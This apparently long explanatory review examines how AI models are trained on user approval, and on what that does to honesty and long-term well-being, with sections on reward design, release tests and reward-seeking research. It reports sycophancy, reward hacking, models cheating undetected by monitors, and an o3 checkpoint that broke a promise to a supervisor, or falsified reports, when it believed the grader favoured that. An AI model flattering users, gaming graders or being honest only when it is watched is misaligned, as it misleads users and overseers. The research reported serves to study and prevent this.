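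In a longer trial, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025), in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, varied how much Llama-3.1-70B behaved like a friend. They used a steering vector, a fixed set of numbers that shifts a model's activations towards or away from a behaviour. At positive settings, the model joked, claimed to have feelings and showed a personal interest in the user, and at negative settings it was formal and distant. The trial enrolled 2,028 UK adults, who each talked to one version for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks.

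| Outcome | Friendlier versions compared with more distant ones |
|---|---|
| How engaging, first session (0–100) | +11 |
| How engaging, twentieth session (0–100) | +4 |
| How helpful, average over the month (0–100) | +0.2, not significant |
| Sadness when conversations ended (0–100) | +6.0 |
| Intention to seek AI companionship in future (0–100) | +5.8 |
| Emotional health (standard deviations) | 0.00 (95% interval −0.05 to 0.05) |
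| Social health (standard deviations) | +0.04 (95% interval −0.02 to 0.10) |

A developer who chose between these versions based on first impressions, or on how much users wanted to return, would pick a friendly one, but health outcomes were no better for one version than another. Sadness at the end of conversations grew over the month for all versions and slightly faster for the friendly ones, though most of the rise came in the final week, when participants were about to lose access. Kirk and colleagues paid people to come back, so they measured the desire to return rather than actual returns.

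Making the model friendlier also made it less honest. On standard tests, its sycophancy score rose from 36.9% at a strongly negative friendliness setting to 88.6% at a strongly positive one, though both settings were somewhat beyond the range used in the trial.

An assistant can also leave people worse off while being completely honest. *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026) reports three experiments in which people worked through fraction problems or reading questions, some with GPT-5 in a sidebar. The researchers had given GPT-5 the fraction problems and their solutions, so a participant could type "answer?" and get the right one. They then removed the assistant without warning and gave participants three more questions. Participants could skip any question, and wrong answers carried no penalty.

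| Task | People analysed | Solved alone, after AI / control | Skipped, after AI / control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fractions | 305 | 57% / 74% | 20% / 11% |
| Fractions, with a pretest | 585 | 71% / 77% | 10% / 7%, not significant |
| Reading | 168 | 76% / 89% | 8% / 1% |

The gap in the first experiment is probably too large. Liu and colleagues excluded people who couldn't solve at least three of the first twelve problems, but participants with the assistant could pass this check by copying its answers. The exclusions removed 43 of 163 people from the control group and only 6 of 191 from the AI group, which left more weak participants in the AI group. The second experiment solved this by testing everyone beforehand without help, and the gap there was six points.

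In that experiment, 61% of the AI group said they had mainly asked for answers, and they later solved 65% of the problems on their own. Those who had asked for hints solved 76%, about the same as the control group. Participants chose how to use the assistant, so the hints may not have caused the higher score. We also don't know how long the effect lasts, because the test came right after a session of about 15 minutes.

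Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, randomly assigned 625 active ChatGPT users to give up AI assistants for either one day or fourteen. The longer break made people slightly less lonely (p = 0.03), and the difference remained two weeks after they resumed using AI. They also met more people and spent more time socialising, partly because they asked others for help they would otherwise have sought from an assistant. Most of them used AI mainly for productivity, not for company. The break may have hurt their work, so lower loneliness doesn't mean they were better off overall. But a company that measured only usage would have counted the break entirely as a loss.

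For periods longer than a month, the evidence is only correlational. *Wellbeing and AI use* (Anthropic, 2026) finds that users' well-being tended to be more closely linked to how they approached AI than to how much they used Claude. *Anthropic Study of 2,000 Claude Users* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the company surveyed 2,192 people in March 2026, reached 624 of them again in September, and matched their answers with usage records. The Chinese outlet 字母榜 (2026) reports in *有了AI之后，你过得更好了吗？* that people's average rating of their own capability fell from 4.21 to 4.12 over the six months, the only one of four well-being measures to fall significantly. Among 18- to 24-year-olds, it fell by 0.27. The study had no comparison group of people who didn't use AI, so Claude may not have caused the drop. People who feel in control of their lives may also be more likely to use AI deliberately. Still, if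 the amount of use is only weakly related to well-being, it is a poor proxy for well-being in training.

### A mode optimised for well-being

Ashton Anderson, Harsh Kumar, Louis Tay and Karina Vold argue in *Position* that companies should offer at least one widely accessible mode optimised for long-term well-being. Users would switch it on themselves for relationships, habits and hard decisions. They think immediate preference is still a reasonable target for coding or summarising.

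The user would choose whether the assistant acts as a "concierge" that carries out requests, a "collaborator" that thinks a problem through with the user, or a "coach" that challenges the user when it matters. If the assistant pushed back, it would briefly explain why, citing the evidence or the user's stated goals, and the user could always overrule it.

Anderson and colleagues organise the design around three tensions, which training on ratings already settles by default:

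- **Immediate or long-term.** Success is currently whatever the user endorses at the end of a turn. The new mode would instead look at later clarity, regret and progress towards goals.
- **Individual or collective.** Ratings reflect only the current user's satisfaction. The new mode would add limits on harm to other people and on damage to shared facts, and would check whether some groups get more agreement than others.
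- **Autonomy or guidance.** Assistants now comply unless a safety rule intervenes. The new mode would let them disagree, within the role the user picked.

The second tension is a problem for all seven measures in the table because each one describes only the user. In Cheng and colleagues' experiments, people who received endorsement were less likely to apologise to the other person in their dispute. That person never rates the assistant and wouldn't appear in a survey of its users.

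### Turning a late outcome into a reward

Someone who talks to an assistant every day for six months may receive a thousand replies and answer one survey. If the survey shows that they are worse off, developers have to work out which of those replies training should discourage. This credit assignment problem pushes developers towards signals available for every reply, such as predicted approval. Anderson and colleagues describe three alternative kinds of signal, each more expensive than the last.

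The easiest measures to use are markers that a grader can score in a single reply, such as whether the reply helps the user live with uncertainty, invites them to consider another person's view, or keeps emotional support separate from agreement. Psychologists have linked such qualities to well-being, but an assistant that displays them may not make its users better off, so someone has to check the markers against real outcomes.

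*Open Benchmark of AI Impact on Humans (ImpactBench)*, by Archiwaranguprok, Kirkland and colleagues, uses a language model to judge simulated conversations on 809 measures of helpful or harmful behaviour. Across ten models and 48,540 conversations, the models showed the desirable behaviour in 68.7% of evaluations but avoided the undesirable behaviour in only 53.1%. They did worst at supporting users' learning and skills, which fits the results of Liu and colleagues. In 83.3% of the cases they reviewed, most experts agreed with the judge, which is evidence that it rates conversations much as experts do. Because the users were simulated, the results can't show that anyone's life went better.

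The next option is a value model, which reads a conversation in progress and predicts how things will turn out for the user. Each reply earns the change in that prediction. Suppose the value model gives a 50% chance of a good outcome at the start, 70% after the first reply and 40% after the second. A third reply ends the conversation, and two weeks later the user reports that things went well, which counts as 1. The rewards are

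first reply: 0.7 − 0.5 = +0.2

second reply: 0.4 − 0.7 = −0.3

third reply: 1 − 0.4 = +0.6.

They add up to 0.5, the outcome minus the prediction made before the assistant wrote anything, because the predictions in between cancel out. A poor value model may therefore slow training, but it doesn't change which conversations get the highest total reward. This technique is called potential-based shaping.

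The guarantee holds only if the developer waits for the real outcome. If the value model's last prediction replaces it, the total becomes that prediction minus 0.5, and the assistant can get more reward by writing whatever raises the prediction. Shaping spreads the reward for a known outcome over many replies, but somebody still has to find out the outcome and decide whether it was good.

The third option, which takes the most resources, is to compare whole conversations by their results. Anderson and colleagues describe someone who keeps asking for reassurance about a love interest's ambiguous behaviour. Saying once that the other person is "probably just busy" does no harm. Repeating it for weeks can delay an honest look at the situation, even though no single reply deserves a bad score. A developer could compare whole histories and favour the ones that ended in less regret. This avoids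 dividing the credit between replies, but the developer has to wait for the outcome before labelling each history.

### Short-term predictors and recommender systems

A developer who can't wait for the long-run result may look for something measurable now that predicts it. But the measure must still predict that result after a model has been trained to increase it. Even if users who write "I'll try that" tend to be glad of the advice a month later, a model rewarded for eliciting those words will soon elicit them from users who gain nothing.

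In Kirk and colleagues' trial, participants rated the friendly versions of a model as more engaging, but this lead was nearly three times as large in the first session as in the twentieth. Helpfulness ratings didn't favour the friendly versions and held fairly steady over the month, so they were a safer guide for choosing between versions. They were not reliable for people who talked about personal problems, though, because those people found the model less helpful as the weeks went on.

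Recommender systems, the programs that choose which videos, posts or products to show people, have faced the same difficulty for longer. *Reward Shaping for User Satisfaction* (Christakopoulou, Xu and colleagues, 2025) describes a method for a large commercial platform. The platform asks some users how satisfied they were with items they consumed, to learn what clicks and viewing time don't show. Answers exist for only a tiny fraction of items, so a second model learns to predict the missing ones. The recommender's reward then includes predicted satisfaction, and both models keep training together. The paper reports promising results from live experiments.

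The Knight-Georgetown Institute's *Long-Term User Value* (2025) ranks users' own settings as the best evidence of long-term value, because people choose them deliberately, followed by surveys and then predictions based on surveys. It considers short-term engagement insufficient evidence. It also suggests using outside surveys of regret to check whether a platform serves its users' long-term preferences. For an assistant, that would mean training on one set of survey answers and keeping a separate regret survey out of training, so that the model can't learn to satisfy both.

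Assistants are harder to train this way than recommenders. A recommender chooses from existing items, while an assistant writes a new reply each time. The assistant can therefore try many more variations and is more likely to produce wording that the satisfaction predictor overrates.

### How many people a company would have to ask

The effects of switching from one version of an assistant to another are likely to be small compared with everything else in a person's life. To compare two versions, a developer needs roughly

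n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² / d²

respondents in each group, where d is the size of the effect in standard deviations. The figure 1.96 limits the risk of a false alarm to 5%, and 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting an effect of that size. The last column below assumes that 2% of the people invited to a survey answer it.

| Effect (standard deviations) | Respondents per group | Invitations per group |
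|---|---|---|
| 0.30 | 175 | 8,700 |
| 0.10 | 1,570 | 78,500 |
| 0.05 | 6,280 | 314,000 |
| 0.02 | 39,200 | 1,960,000 |

Academic trials usually aim to detect effects of the size at the top of this table. In *Tailored to you*, Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues (2026) used a five-day experiment at Google DeepMind to measure, among other things, whether people regretted what they had disclosed to a chatbot. They planned for about 380 people per group to detect effects of 0.30, using stricter statistical standards than the formula above.

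An effect of 0.05 is tiny for an individual. Between a random user of each version, the user of the better one would have the better outcome 51.4% of the time. OpenAI's *Introducing MentalHealthBench* (2026) reports that ChatGPT has more than a billion weekly users, and at that scale an effect this small could still matter. Inviting 628,000 people to compare two releases would involve fewer than one in a thousand of those users.

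A company needs fewer respondents if it surveys the same people before and after. If the two scores have a correlation of 0.8, adjusting for the first removes 64% of the variation in the second, so each group needs 2,260 respondents instead of 6,280. Kirk and colleagues adjusted for earlier scores, which helps explain how they estimated the effect on emotional health to within 0.05 standard deviations with only about 800 people per group.

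Low response rates distort survey results more than small samples do. Suppose that, for each of two versions of an assistant, 20% of users regret following its advice, and that 2% of users normally answer the survey. If one version makes disappointed users give up on the product, so that only 1% of them answer, regret among its respondents comes out at 11% instead of 20%, and that version looks better. Sending more invitations would not correct the error, but it would make the company more confident in the wrong result.

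Recruiting fewer people and paying them to stay would be safer. About 95% of Luettgau and colleagues' participants came back for the follow-up. At the £12 an hour that Kirk and colleagues paid, two ten-minute surveys of 12,560 people would cost around £50,000 before recruitment fees, a small sum for a large AI company. Paid participants may differ from ordinary users, but at least the company would know who had dropped out.

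Scoring single replies this way is still impractical, because one reply among a thousand will usually have a far smaller effect than a whole new version. Even if the better of two replies improved someone's outcome by 0.05 standard deviations, comparing one person who got it with one who got the other would favour the better reply only 51.4% of the time. It would take several hundred such comparisons to provide as much information as one comparison by a rater who picks the better reply 75% of the time. Each outcome comparison would also need two people with much the same problem and a wait of weeks or months.

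Long-run measurement is also slow, which is an obstacle even to comparing releases. Artificial Analysis's results for GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra came only two months apart, so a six-month survey of the first would end after that model had been replaced. A company could learn something more lasting by testing a behaviour, as Kirk and colleagues did with friendliness. If it found that six months of milder flattery left people better off, that result would probably still be useful several models later.

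### Feasibility, privacy and paternalism

*Position* responds to the objection that long-run measurement is too noisy and intrusive. It agrees that such measurement is hard, but points out that the alternative is to optimise engagement and retention, which also shape people's lives and which nobody audits. It calls for opt-in follow-ups that collect as little data as possible.

This is a good answer for comparing versions, because the company needs to know only which version a person used and what they said in the survey, and doesn't have to read their chats. Training on outcomes is more intrusive, since the developer must link the text of someone's conversations about, say, their marriage to what later happened in it. A noisy well-being score also isn't fit for training just because engagement metrics are flawed. Anderson and colleagues seem to accept this, as they would use follow-ups first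 for evaluation, and for training only after researchers had validated them.

Another objection is that a company which optimises for well-being will impose its own idea of a good life. The paper's safeguards are that users choose the mode, see reasons for any pushback and can switch it off, though it acknowledges that defaults and labels can still steer people. These safeguards work well when the user has set the goal, since someone who asks a coach for help finishing a thesis has little reason to complain if it asks about the thesis. They work less well when the user hasn't settled on a goal. If a user can't decide whether to leave a partner, neither staying nor leaving counts as progress until somebody decides which outcome is better.

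The freedom to opt out also limits what the mode can achieve. A person who enjoys being told that a conspiracy is real has no reason to switch on an assistant that would question it, and someone who does switch it on can overrule it just when it is meant to help. An opt-in mode will mostly reach people who already want to hear hard truths. That limit may be acceptable for coaching, where it comes from respecting users' choices, but users shouldn't have to select a special mode to get honest answers, such as being told that their ticket wasn't booked.

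Another objection is that companies could leave training alone and change only the product, for instance through instructions and settings. Anderson and colleagues reply that a model's training for approval will keep undermining such changes. However, OpenAI's experience with a study mode for ChatGPT suggests that instructions alone can have some effect.

### What OpenAI promised and what it has published

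After withdrawing the flattering GPT-4o update in April 2025, OpenAI said it was revising its use of feedback to "heavily weight long-term user satisfaction". In August it wrote that it had changed how it used feedback and was improving its measurement of long-term usefulness in the real world. Satisfaction is different from usefulness, since people can be satisfied for years with an assistant that has taught them something false. OpenAI gives no weight or result in either post, and the only long-term quantity it names in the August post is how often people return.

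Earlier in 2025, OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab had already studied how emotional use of ChatGPT relates to users' well-being, and found that both the model's behaviour and the user's could affect it.

Its most detailed work on long-run benefit since then concerns education. OpenAI's *New tools for understanding AI and learning outcomes* (2026) begins with a randomised trial of study mode, which uses special instructions to make ChatGPT guide students through a problem and check their understanding instead of just answering. More than 300 college students prepared for two exams, either with study mode or with online resources such as Google Search and YouTube, without AI. Those offered study mode scored about 15% higher in microeconomics. In neuroscience, the difference was too small to distinguish from chance, and technical problems had reduced some students' study time. The trial had no group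 using ordinary ChatGPT, so it can't show whether guided help works better than plain answers.

OpenAI concluded that exam scores were too narrow and built a set of tools to follow learners over time. Automatic graders score learning moments in de-identified conversations and track changes in the same learner over months. Standard tests of critical thinking, creativity and memory provide an outside check. OpenAI tracks, among other qualities, how far students direct their own studies and how well they persist. Liu and colleagues found that persistence could suffer after a short session with an assistant. The company says it wants to use the results to improve its models, which would make the results a long-run training signal.

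A study with nearly 20,000 Estonian students aged 16 to 18 is under way to validate these tools. If half of them served as a comparison group, the smallest effect the study could detect would be about 0.04 standard deviations, or somewhat larger if whole schools, rather than individual students, were assigned to each group. Education is the easiest place to start, because schools already agree on many of the goals, test students regularly and keep in touch with them for years.

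OpenAI has published benchmarks for other subjects. It developed MentalHealthBench with more than 80 licensed mental health experts to evaluate a model's responses in realistic conversations. Its *LifeVal* measures how well AI helps people with everyday tasks such as finding childcare and dealing with government paperwork. An expert's view of a response to someone in distress is much better evidence than a thumbs-up, and a developer can obtain it before release. But like the markers that Anderson and colleagues propose, it is only a prediction about that person until somebody asks them how they are doing.

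## Combining signals and deciding what to release

A company that adopted every remedy described so far would have scores for flattery, deception, admitted doubt and later outcomes, as well as predicted thumbs-up and everything else it already rewards. It would still have to decide how to combine them. The weighted sum in the business-plan example lets a gain on any score offset a loss on another, so a large enough gain in approval makes up for any loss of honesty. Giving honesty more weight increases the penalty for a dishonest answer, but a dishonest answer that is popular enough will still score higher than an honest one.

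### An honesty floor

A developer can instead set a minimum level of honesty and maximise the other rewards subject to it:

maximise the average of R(x, y), minus the usual drift penalty, while keeping the share of dishonest responses at or below ε.

R is the weighted sum of the other rewards, including approval, and ε is the largest share of dishonest responses the developer will accept. To enforce the limit, the algorithm subtracts a penalty λ from the reward of each dishonest response and adjusts λ after every round:

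new λ = old λ + step × (measured share − ε), but never below zero.

The penalty grows while the model is below the floor and shrinks when the model is above it. This procedure finds a penalty by trial and error, whereas Shapira and colleagues' formula calculates one in advance from the reward scores.

With a weight of 1 on thumbs-up, the model in the business-plan example ended up flattering 98% of the time. Suppose the developer will accept flattery 5% of the time. If the step size is 0.1 and the model trains fully between adjustments, the flattering share falls from 98% to 88%, 57%, 32% and 22%, and approaches 5% as the penalty λ approaches 0.337. The table compares this with a penalty fixed at 0.337.

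| Weight on thumbs-up | Flattering share, no penalty | Flattering share, fixed penalty | Penalty the floor settles on | Flattering share with the floor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.2% | under 0.1% | 0 | 0.2% |
| 0.4 | 10% | under 0.1% | 0.037 | 5% |
| 1.0 | 98% | 5% | 0.337 | 5% |
| 1.2 | 99.7% | 28% | 0.437 | 5% |
| 2.0 | over 99.9% | 99.9% | 0.837 | 5% |

The fixed penalty works at the approval weight it was designed for, but a slightly higher weight brings back much of the flattery. With the floor, a higher weight only increases the penalty. The floor would be useful when a company changes several things at once, as OpenAI did in April 2025, and unintentionally weakens a restraint. But λ can respond only to what the developer measures, and OpenAI wasn't measuring sycophancy before release.

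A floor on average honesty can also leave a small group of users unprotected. In Williams and colleagues' experiment, as few as 2% of simulated users rewarded harmful encouragement. A model that flattered all of those users and nobody else would be honest 98% of the time, so it would meet the floor and λ would stay at zero. To prevent this, a developer would need separate floors, each with its own λ, for the subjects and groups where flattery does the most damage, though this would protect only the groups somebody had thought to define.

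Grading errors matter more here than with a fixed penalty. Take the earlier grader, which catches 90% of dishonest responses and wrongly flags 5% of honest ones. If 5% of responses are dishonest, it will flag 9.25% of all responses, so a developer aiming for that level of dishonesty should limit flags to 9.25%. A limit of 4% would be lower than the 5% flag rate of a perfectly honest model. λ would keep growing, increasing the pressure on the model to avoid anything that looked like praise, or to flatter in ways the grader missed. It would be sensible to estimate the rate of false flags before setting the limit, and to cap λ.

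### A strict order of priority

A developer can rank the goals in a strict order, such as honesty, then helpfulness, then approval. A lower goal counts only when responses tie on every higher one. The flattering answer to the business plan then loses to a more honest one, no matter how much weight thumbs-up ratings have.

Scores rarely tie, which is a problem for a strict order. Suppose a detailed critique of the plan scores 0.98 for honesty, and a reply that declines to judge business plans scores 1.00. Under a strict order the refusal wins, although the difference of 0.02 is probably noise. With a floor of 0.95, both replies would pass, and the critique would then win on helpfulness. The developer could get the same result from a strict order by treating scores within 0.05 of each other as ties, but the order would then work much like a floor.

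Strict priority makes most sense for faults that the developer can prove from a record. If a booking tool returned an error and the reply says the ticket is booked, the developer can give that reply the lowest possible reward, however well it scores on everything else. If every sample contains the false claim, GRPO has nothing better to reinforce, so the developer would first have to show the model honest examples. Sycophancy comes in degrees and graders often misjudge it, so a floor suits it better. A weighted sum is good enough for qualities such as length and formatting, where a poor trade-off does little harm.

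### Meta's chatbot for engagement

*CharacterFlywheel* (Nie et al.) describes 15 versions of Meta's social chatbot, which the company developed with engagement as the stated goal. The chatbot plays characters that users create on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. Meta released eight of the versions publicly and put each through a seven-day A/B test.

The tests measured "breadth", the share of periods in the test week in which the average user was active, and "depth", the average amount of use among people who used the chatbot at all. Depth alone can mislead because it rises when a version drives away light users, though breadth would then fall. Seven of the eight versions improved on both measures. The largest gains were 8.8% in breadth and 19.4% in depth.

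The main reward came from a model trained on annotators' judgements of which of two responses was more engaging. Meta also trained models to predict what users would do, such as click thumbs-up or continue the conversation within ten minutes. The team decided that these predictors were unsuitable as direct rewards in reinforcement learning, because they had several biases:

- Users often gave no thumbs-up to a clarifying question and saved it for the final answer, so the predictor favoured long answers over questions.
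- They tended to click at the end of a conversation, where thanks and goodnights are common, so the predictor came to favour flattery. Nie and colleagues compare this to ChatGPT's sycophancy problem.
- The ratio of positive to negative reactions differed between uses such as romantic role-play and image generation. A predictor could therefore score well by recognising the type of conversation.
- The predictors relied too much on how satisfied the user had seemed earlier in the chat, and too little on the latest response.

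The bias towards flattery can arise even if nobody prefers flattery, because people click when they say goodbye and a predictor can't separate the pleasantries from the reason for the click. Asking users to value honesty more would therefore not remove the bias.

Version 12 was trained too hard on an imperfect reward. Before each release, the team checked how often its reward models scored the new version's responses higher than the old one's. Successful versions usually won 50–65% of these comparisons. Version 12 won 70.7% under the reward model trained on user traffic, but only 43.7% under the one trained on internal conversations. With real users, breadth rose by only 0.05% and depth fell by 2.9%. Emoji use had also risen sharply.

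The team now treats a wide gap between the two reward models as a warning. It aims for a win rate of about 60% and sets a ceiling of 65%, although one passage of the paper gives the ceiling as 70%. The ceiling serves a similar purpose to the drift penalty, but it limits the rise in the reward score rather than the change in the model's wording.

Meta kept the thumbs-up and continuation predictors only as extra scores for ranking candidate responses. If the top-ranked of N candidates scores well enough, it becomes an example for the next version to imitate. This best-of-N sampling limits the damage from a biased score, because it can make any kind of response at most N times as common. For example, if 10% of responses are flattering and a flattering one always ranks first, picking the best of four raises the share to 34%. In the business-plan example, reinforcement learning raised it from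 10% to 98%.

The protection weakens each time the company repeats the process. Starting from 34%, a second round would give 81% and a third 99.9%. These figures are a worst case because Meta's ranking also used other scores, but Meta did rebuild these examples for every new version.

These safeguards protected engagement against poor proxies for it, but they weren't meant to protect honesty. None of the eleven response characteristics that Nie and colleagues list as their most significant measures concerns flattery or deception. Positive sentiment rose from about 45% to 60% of responses, which the team counts as an improvement. Some of the increase may have been undeserved praise, but nobody checked. Responses could drift steadily towards flattery and still pass all of Meta's checks, as long as users kept responding well.

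In a smaller experiment, the team hid all emojis from the reward model so that it couldn't favour them. The average number of emojis per response still rose from 0.2 to 0.48 over 120 training steps, because the model being trained was copying the style of earlier turns in its training conversations. Similarly, correcting the reward alone may not be enough to remove flattery if those conversations contain flattering replies.

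### Deciding what to release

Companies face the same choice of designs when they pick which candidate to release. In April 2025, OpenAI weighed some testers' unease about GPT-4o against good A/B results and went with the A/B results. In its post-mortem, OpenAI committed to blocking launches over hallucination, deception, reliability or personality problems, even when A/B results are good and the only evidence of a problem is a rough measurement or a tester's impression. It was also adding sycophancy tests to its release process, considering an opt-in "alpha" phase for users who want to give direct feedback, and planning to list known limitations even for minor updates. OpenAI didn't specify in the post-mortem what sycophancy score would block a launch, so outsiders can't tell how strict the new test is.

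Such a test works as a floor only if a candidate that fails it is rejected, however good its A/B result. The company would run the honesty tests first and compare engagement only among the candidates that pass. Even then, if flattery brings people back, the winner will tend to be one of the more flattering candidates that pass.

Comparing each candidate only with the version it replaces is risky too. If the company tolerates an increase of half a percentage point per release, the rate can rise by five points in ten releases. HH's predecessor, GG, was already too sycophantic by Altman's account, so a comparison with GG would have understated HH's sycophancy. A fixed limit or a fixed reference model avoids this.

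Testing for sycophancy costs less than surveying users about their lives. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in the sycophancy rate from 6% to 9%, a company needs about 1,200 conversations per model, which an automatic grader can grade. The labels used to check that grader need more care. When Nie and colleagues tested a reward model against the judgement of one random annotator per comparison, its accuracy was 59.0% both before and after training. On comparisons where three annotators agreed, accuracy rose from 66.8% to 70.9%. A sycophancy test based on single opinions could likewise miss a real change.

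Retesting also makes it easier for a bad candidate to pass. If a candidate that ought to fail has a 10% chance of passing by luck, and the company makes ten superficial revisions and tests each one independently, the chance that at least one passes is 65%. Using new test conversations helps against revisions that fit the old ones too closely, but it doesn't prevent lucky passes, so the company should also limit the number of attempts or require a clearer pass after each failure.

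Human testers can notice faults that no existing test covers. But an unconditional veto would let one tester block a release over a matter of taste, and OpenAI writes that some of its testers were more concerned about changes in tone and style. A workable rule is to pause the launch when a tester objects, until someone has turned the objection into a test. For HH, staff could have written a few hundred conversations in which a user describes a poor plan or a paranoid belief, and counted how often the model endorsed it. If nobody can turn the objection into a test, someone has to decide whether to launch, and that person shouldn't be responsible for usage targets.

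### Models that aim at the grader

Floors, priorities and release tests all depend on graders. A model can satisfy an honesty grader by being honest, or by learning what the grader rewards and producing that. The two look the same as long as the grader is right and the model treats the conversation as graded.

In *Alex Meinke's Shortform* (2026), Alexander Meinke of Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deceptive behaviour, distinguishes reward hacking from reward-seeking, which people often confuse. Reward hacking means taking actions that earn high reward but that the designers didn't intend. Reward-seeking means reasoning about what would earn reward and acting on it. A reward-seeking model may behave well. For example, it might decide not to fake a test result because a grader would probably notice. By the same reasoning, a model could avoid flattery only where it expects a penalty.

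Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, measured reward-seeking by changing what a model believes about its grader. They trained one copy of a model on invented memos, articles and transcripts that described a grader as preferring one thing and OpenAI's leadership as preferring the opposite. They trained a second copy on documents with the preferences swapped. Any difference in how the two copies behave shows whose wishes the model follows. The documents have to give someone else the opposite preference, because a well-meaning model that learned only of the grader's preference might assume that users shared it.

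The team applied this to four checkpoints (saved stages) of a training run for OpenAI's o3 that focused on capabilities and included no safety training. The tests began with harmless choices of coding style, such as single or double quotation marks. Across 14 sets of coding tasks, later checkpoints followed the grader over users, OpenAI's leadership and EU law more often. The results changed much less during training when the documents set two of the other parties against each other, so the models hadn't simply become more responsive to authority. The trend toward the grader was strong on some sets of tasks and weak or uncertain on others.

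The researchers then tested the model's honesty. A supervisor made the model promise not to use a file-editing tool, but the model could complete its coding task only by breaking that promise.

| Checkpoint | Broke the promise, believing the grader rewards finishing the task | Broke the promise, believing the grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

In each case the documents said that OpenAI's leadership wanted the opposite. The late checkpoint was the most honest in the table when it believed that honesty was rewarded, and the least honest when it believed that it wasn't. Rewarding honesty can evidently make such a model behave very honestly, but a developer who saw only the 9% would badly misjudge the model. The pattern was the same in a second test, where the model could falsify regulatory reports.

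Højmark and colleagues checked their method on models they had trained to please the grader, users or the leadership. The method usually identified whom each model was trained to please, but on three of four sets of tasks it showed the user-pleasing model leaning slightly towards the grader. They attribute this mainly to weak training of that model. They also tested a version of the open model gpt-oss-120b that others had trained to cheat on tests. Its preference for the grader's coding style was 86 percentage points, compared with 33 for the original.

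The o3 checkpoints had no safety training, and the tasks involved code rather than personal advice, so none of this shows that released assistants are honest only when they expect a reward. Højmark and colleagues suggest that a model might satisfy users out of habit in ordinary chat and think about graders mainly in tasks that resemble its training. But in a product trained on thumbs-up clicks, the user is one of the graders, so a reward-seeking model would have a reason to flatter them.

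The effect doesn't appear in every model either. In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, LessWrong contributor vigji (2026) tried to reproduce it with Olmo 3, an open model whose developers published checkpoints from before and after reinforcement learning on automatically checked tasks. Olmo was no more inclined to side with the grader after this training.

Researchers are trying to work out which kinds of training make such traits spread. *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by Teun van der Weij and colleagues at Apollo Research, OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, introduces a mathematical framework called Trait Selection Decomposition. The framework quantifies the training pressures that make a trait more or less common, so that developers can address the cause of an unwanted trait. The team has tested it on several training set-ups.

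*Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) uses a similar idea, borrowed from population genetics, to forecast behaviour before reinforcement learning begins. Under GRPO, each batch of training strengthens a behaviour by an amount proportional to

π × Ā,

where π is the share of responses that show the behaviour and Ā is how far those responses score above the group average, on a standardised scale. A behaviour found in 1% of responses with an advantage of 2 gets a push of 0.02, while one found in 40% with an advantage of 0.5 gets 0.2, ten times as much. A rare but well-rewarded habit therefore spreads slowly at first and faster as it becomes common, so a sycophancy test early in training could easily miss it. The report found that using both quantities gave better forecasts than looking only at how common a behaviour was after supervised fine-tuning. A developer could use such a forecast to check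 a proposed mix of rewards before paying for the full run.

The variety of training may matter as well. *Physics of RL* presents a simple mathematical model in which more diverse reinforcement learning makes reward-seeking more likely to emerge. The intuition is that working out what the grader wants helps on every task, unlike a habit suited to only one kind. If this holds for real models, it complicates the case for training honesty across many fields. Such training improved behaviour on unfamiliar tests in Jagadeesh and colleagues' experiment, but the same variety could teach a model to recognise when someone is grading its honesty, rather than to be honest.

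Developers can reduce a model's incentive to fool a monitor by keeping the monitor's verdict out of the reward. Hu, Ward and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing Reward Hacking by Localizing Bad Behavior Instead of Penalizing It*, propose a method called GRAFT. When the monitor flags a response, the model still learns from it, but the update changes only a separate set of added parameters, which the developer deletes afterwards. Because a flag does not lower the reward, training gives the model no incentive to hide the behaviour. Deleting the added parameters also removed some cheating that the monitor had never flagged, perhaps because similar behaviour had become concentrated in those parameters.

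*Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL* (Cloud, 2026) reports these results for models with 135 million to 8 billion parameters, in settings where penalties had taught models to cheat undetected. A related experiment had a similar result with a 32-billion-parameter model that learned from recorded examples of stronger models' work. The experiments used simple monitors and dealt with cheating on tasks, so they don't show whether the method works for flattery, which is harder to separate from ordinary friendliness.

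A developer could also adapt Højmark and colleagues' test into a release check for flattery. The developer would train one copy of the candidate model on invented documents in which graders penalise undeserved praise but users want it, and another copy on documents in which graders reward such praise but users don't want it. Both copies would then review the same weak business plans. If only the first copy was frank, the candidate's good score on an ordinary sycophancy test would be weak evidence of how it would treat users once it believed that nobody was grading.

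## What honesty costs a company, and what could change that

A company could build all the checks described so far and still not use them if it believed that honest assistants lose customers. The third premise, that honesty reduces usage and companies earn from usage, is a chain of four claims: honest answers please people less, people who are less pleased leave, companies lose revenue when they leave, and competition for users therefore makes assistants more sycophantic.

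The experiments on ratings support the first claim when the conversation is about the user's own conduct, but not in every case. In Liang and colleagues' study, for example, shoppers rated an honest assistant almost as highly as a deceptive one even before they learned how their purchases turned out.

The second claim is about a net effect, because flattery drives people away too. Suppose franker answers disappoint 10% of users each month, and 5% of those users leave. The company would lose 0.5% of its users a month, or about 6% a year. If a more flattering version gave 2% of users each month advice that they later recognised as bad, and a quarter of them left, the company would lose just as many.

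### Code orange and code red

In October 2025, two months after OpenAI launched the much less sycophantic GPT-5, its executives declared a "code orange", according to a *New York Times* report summarised in Gizmodo's *OpenAI's 'Code Red' Crisis Memo Teases New Model and Ads in ChatGPT*. They said that ChatGPT faced intense competition and that the safer chatbot wasn't connecting with users, and set a goal of 5% more daily users by the end of the year. Around the same time, OpenAI announced that it would relax some restrictions and allow ChatGPT more "personality".

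This is good evidence that OpenAI's leaders believed the second claim, but weaker evidence that the claim is true, because the safer ChatGPT also had parental controls and messages urging people to take breaks from long conversations. Users may have missed the flattery or disliked the interruptions.

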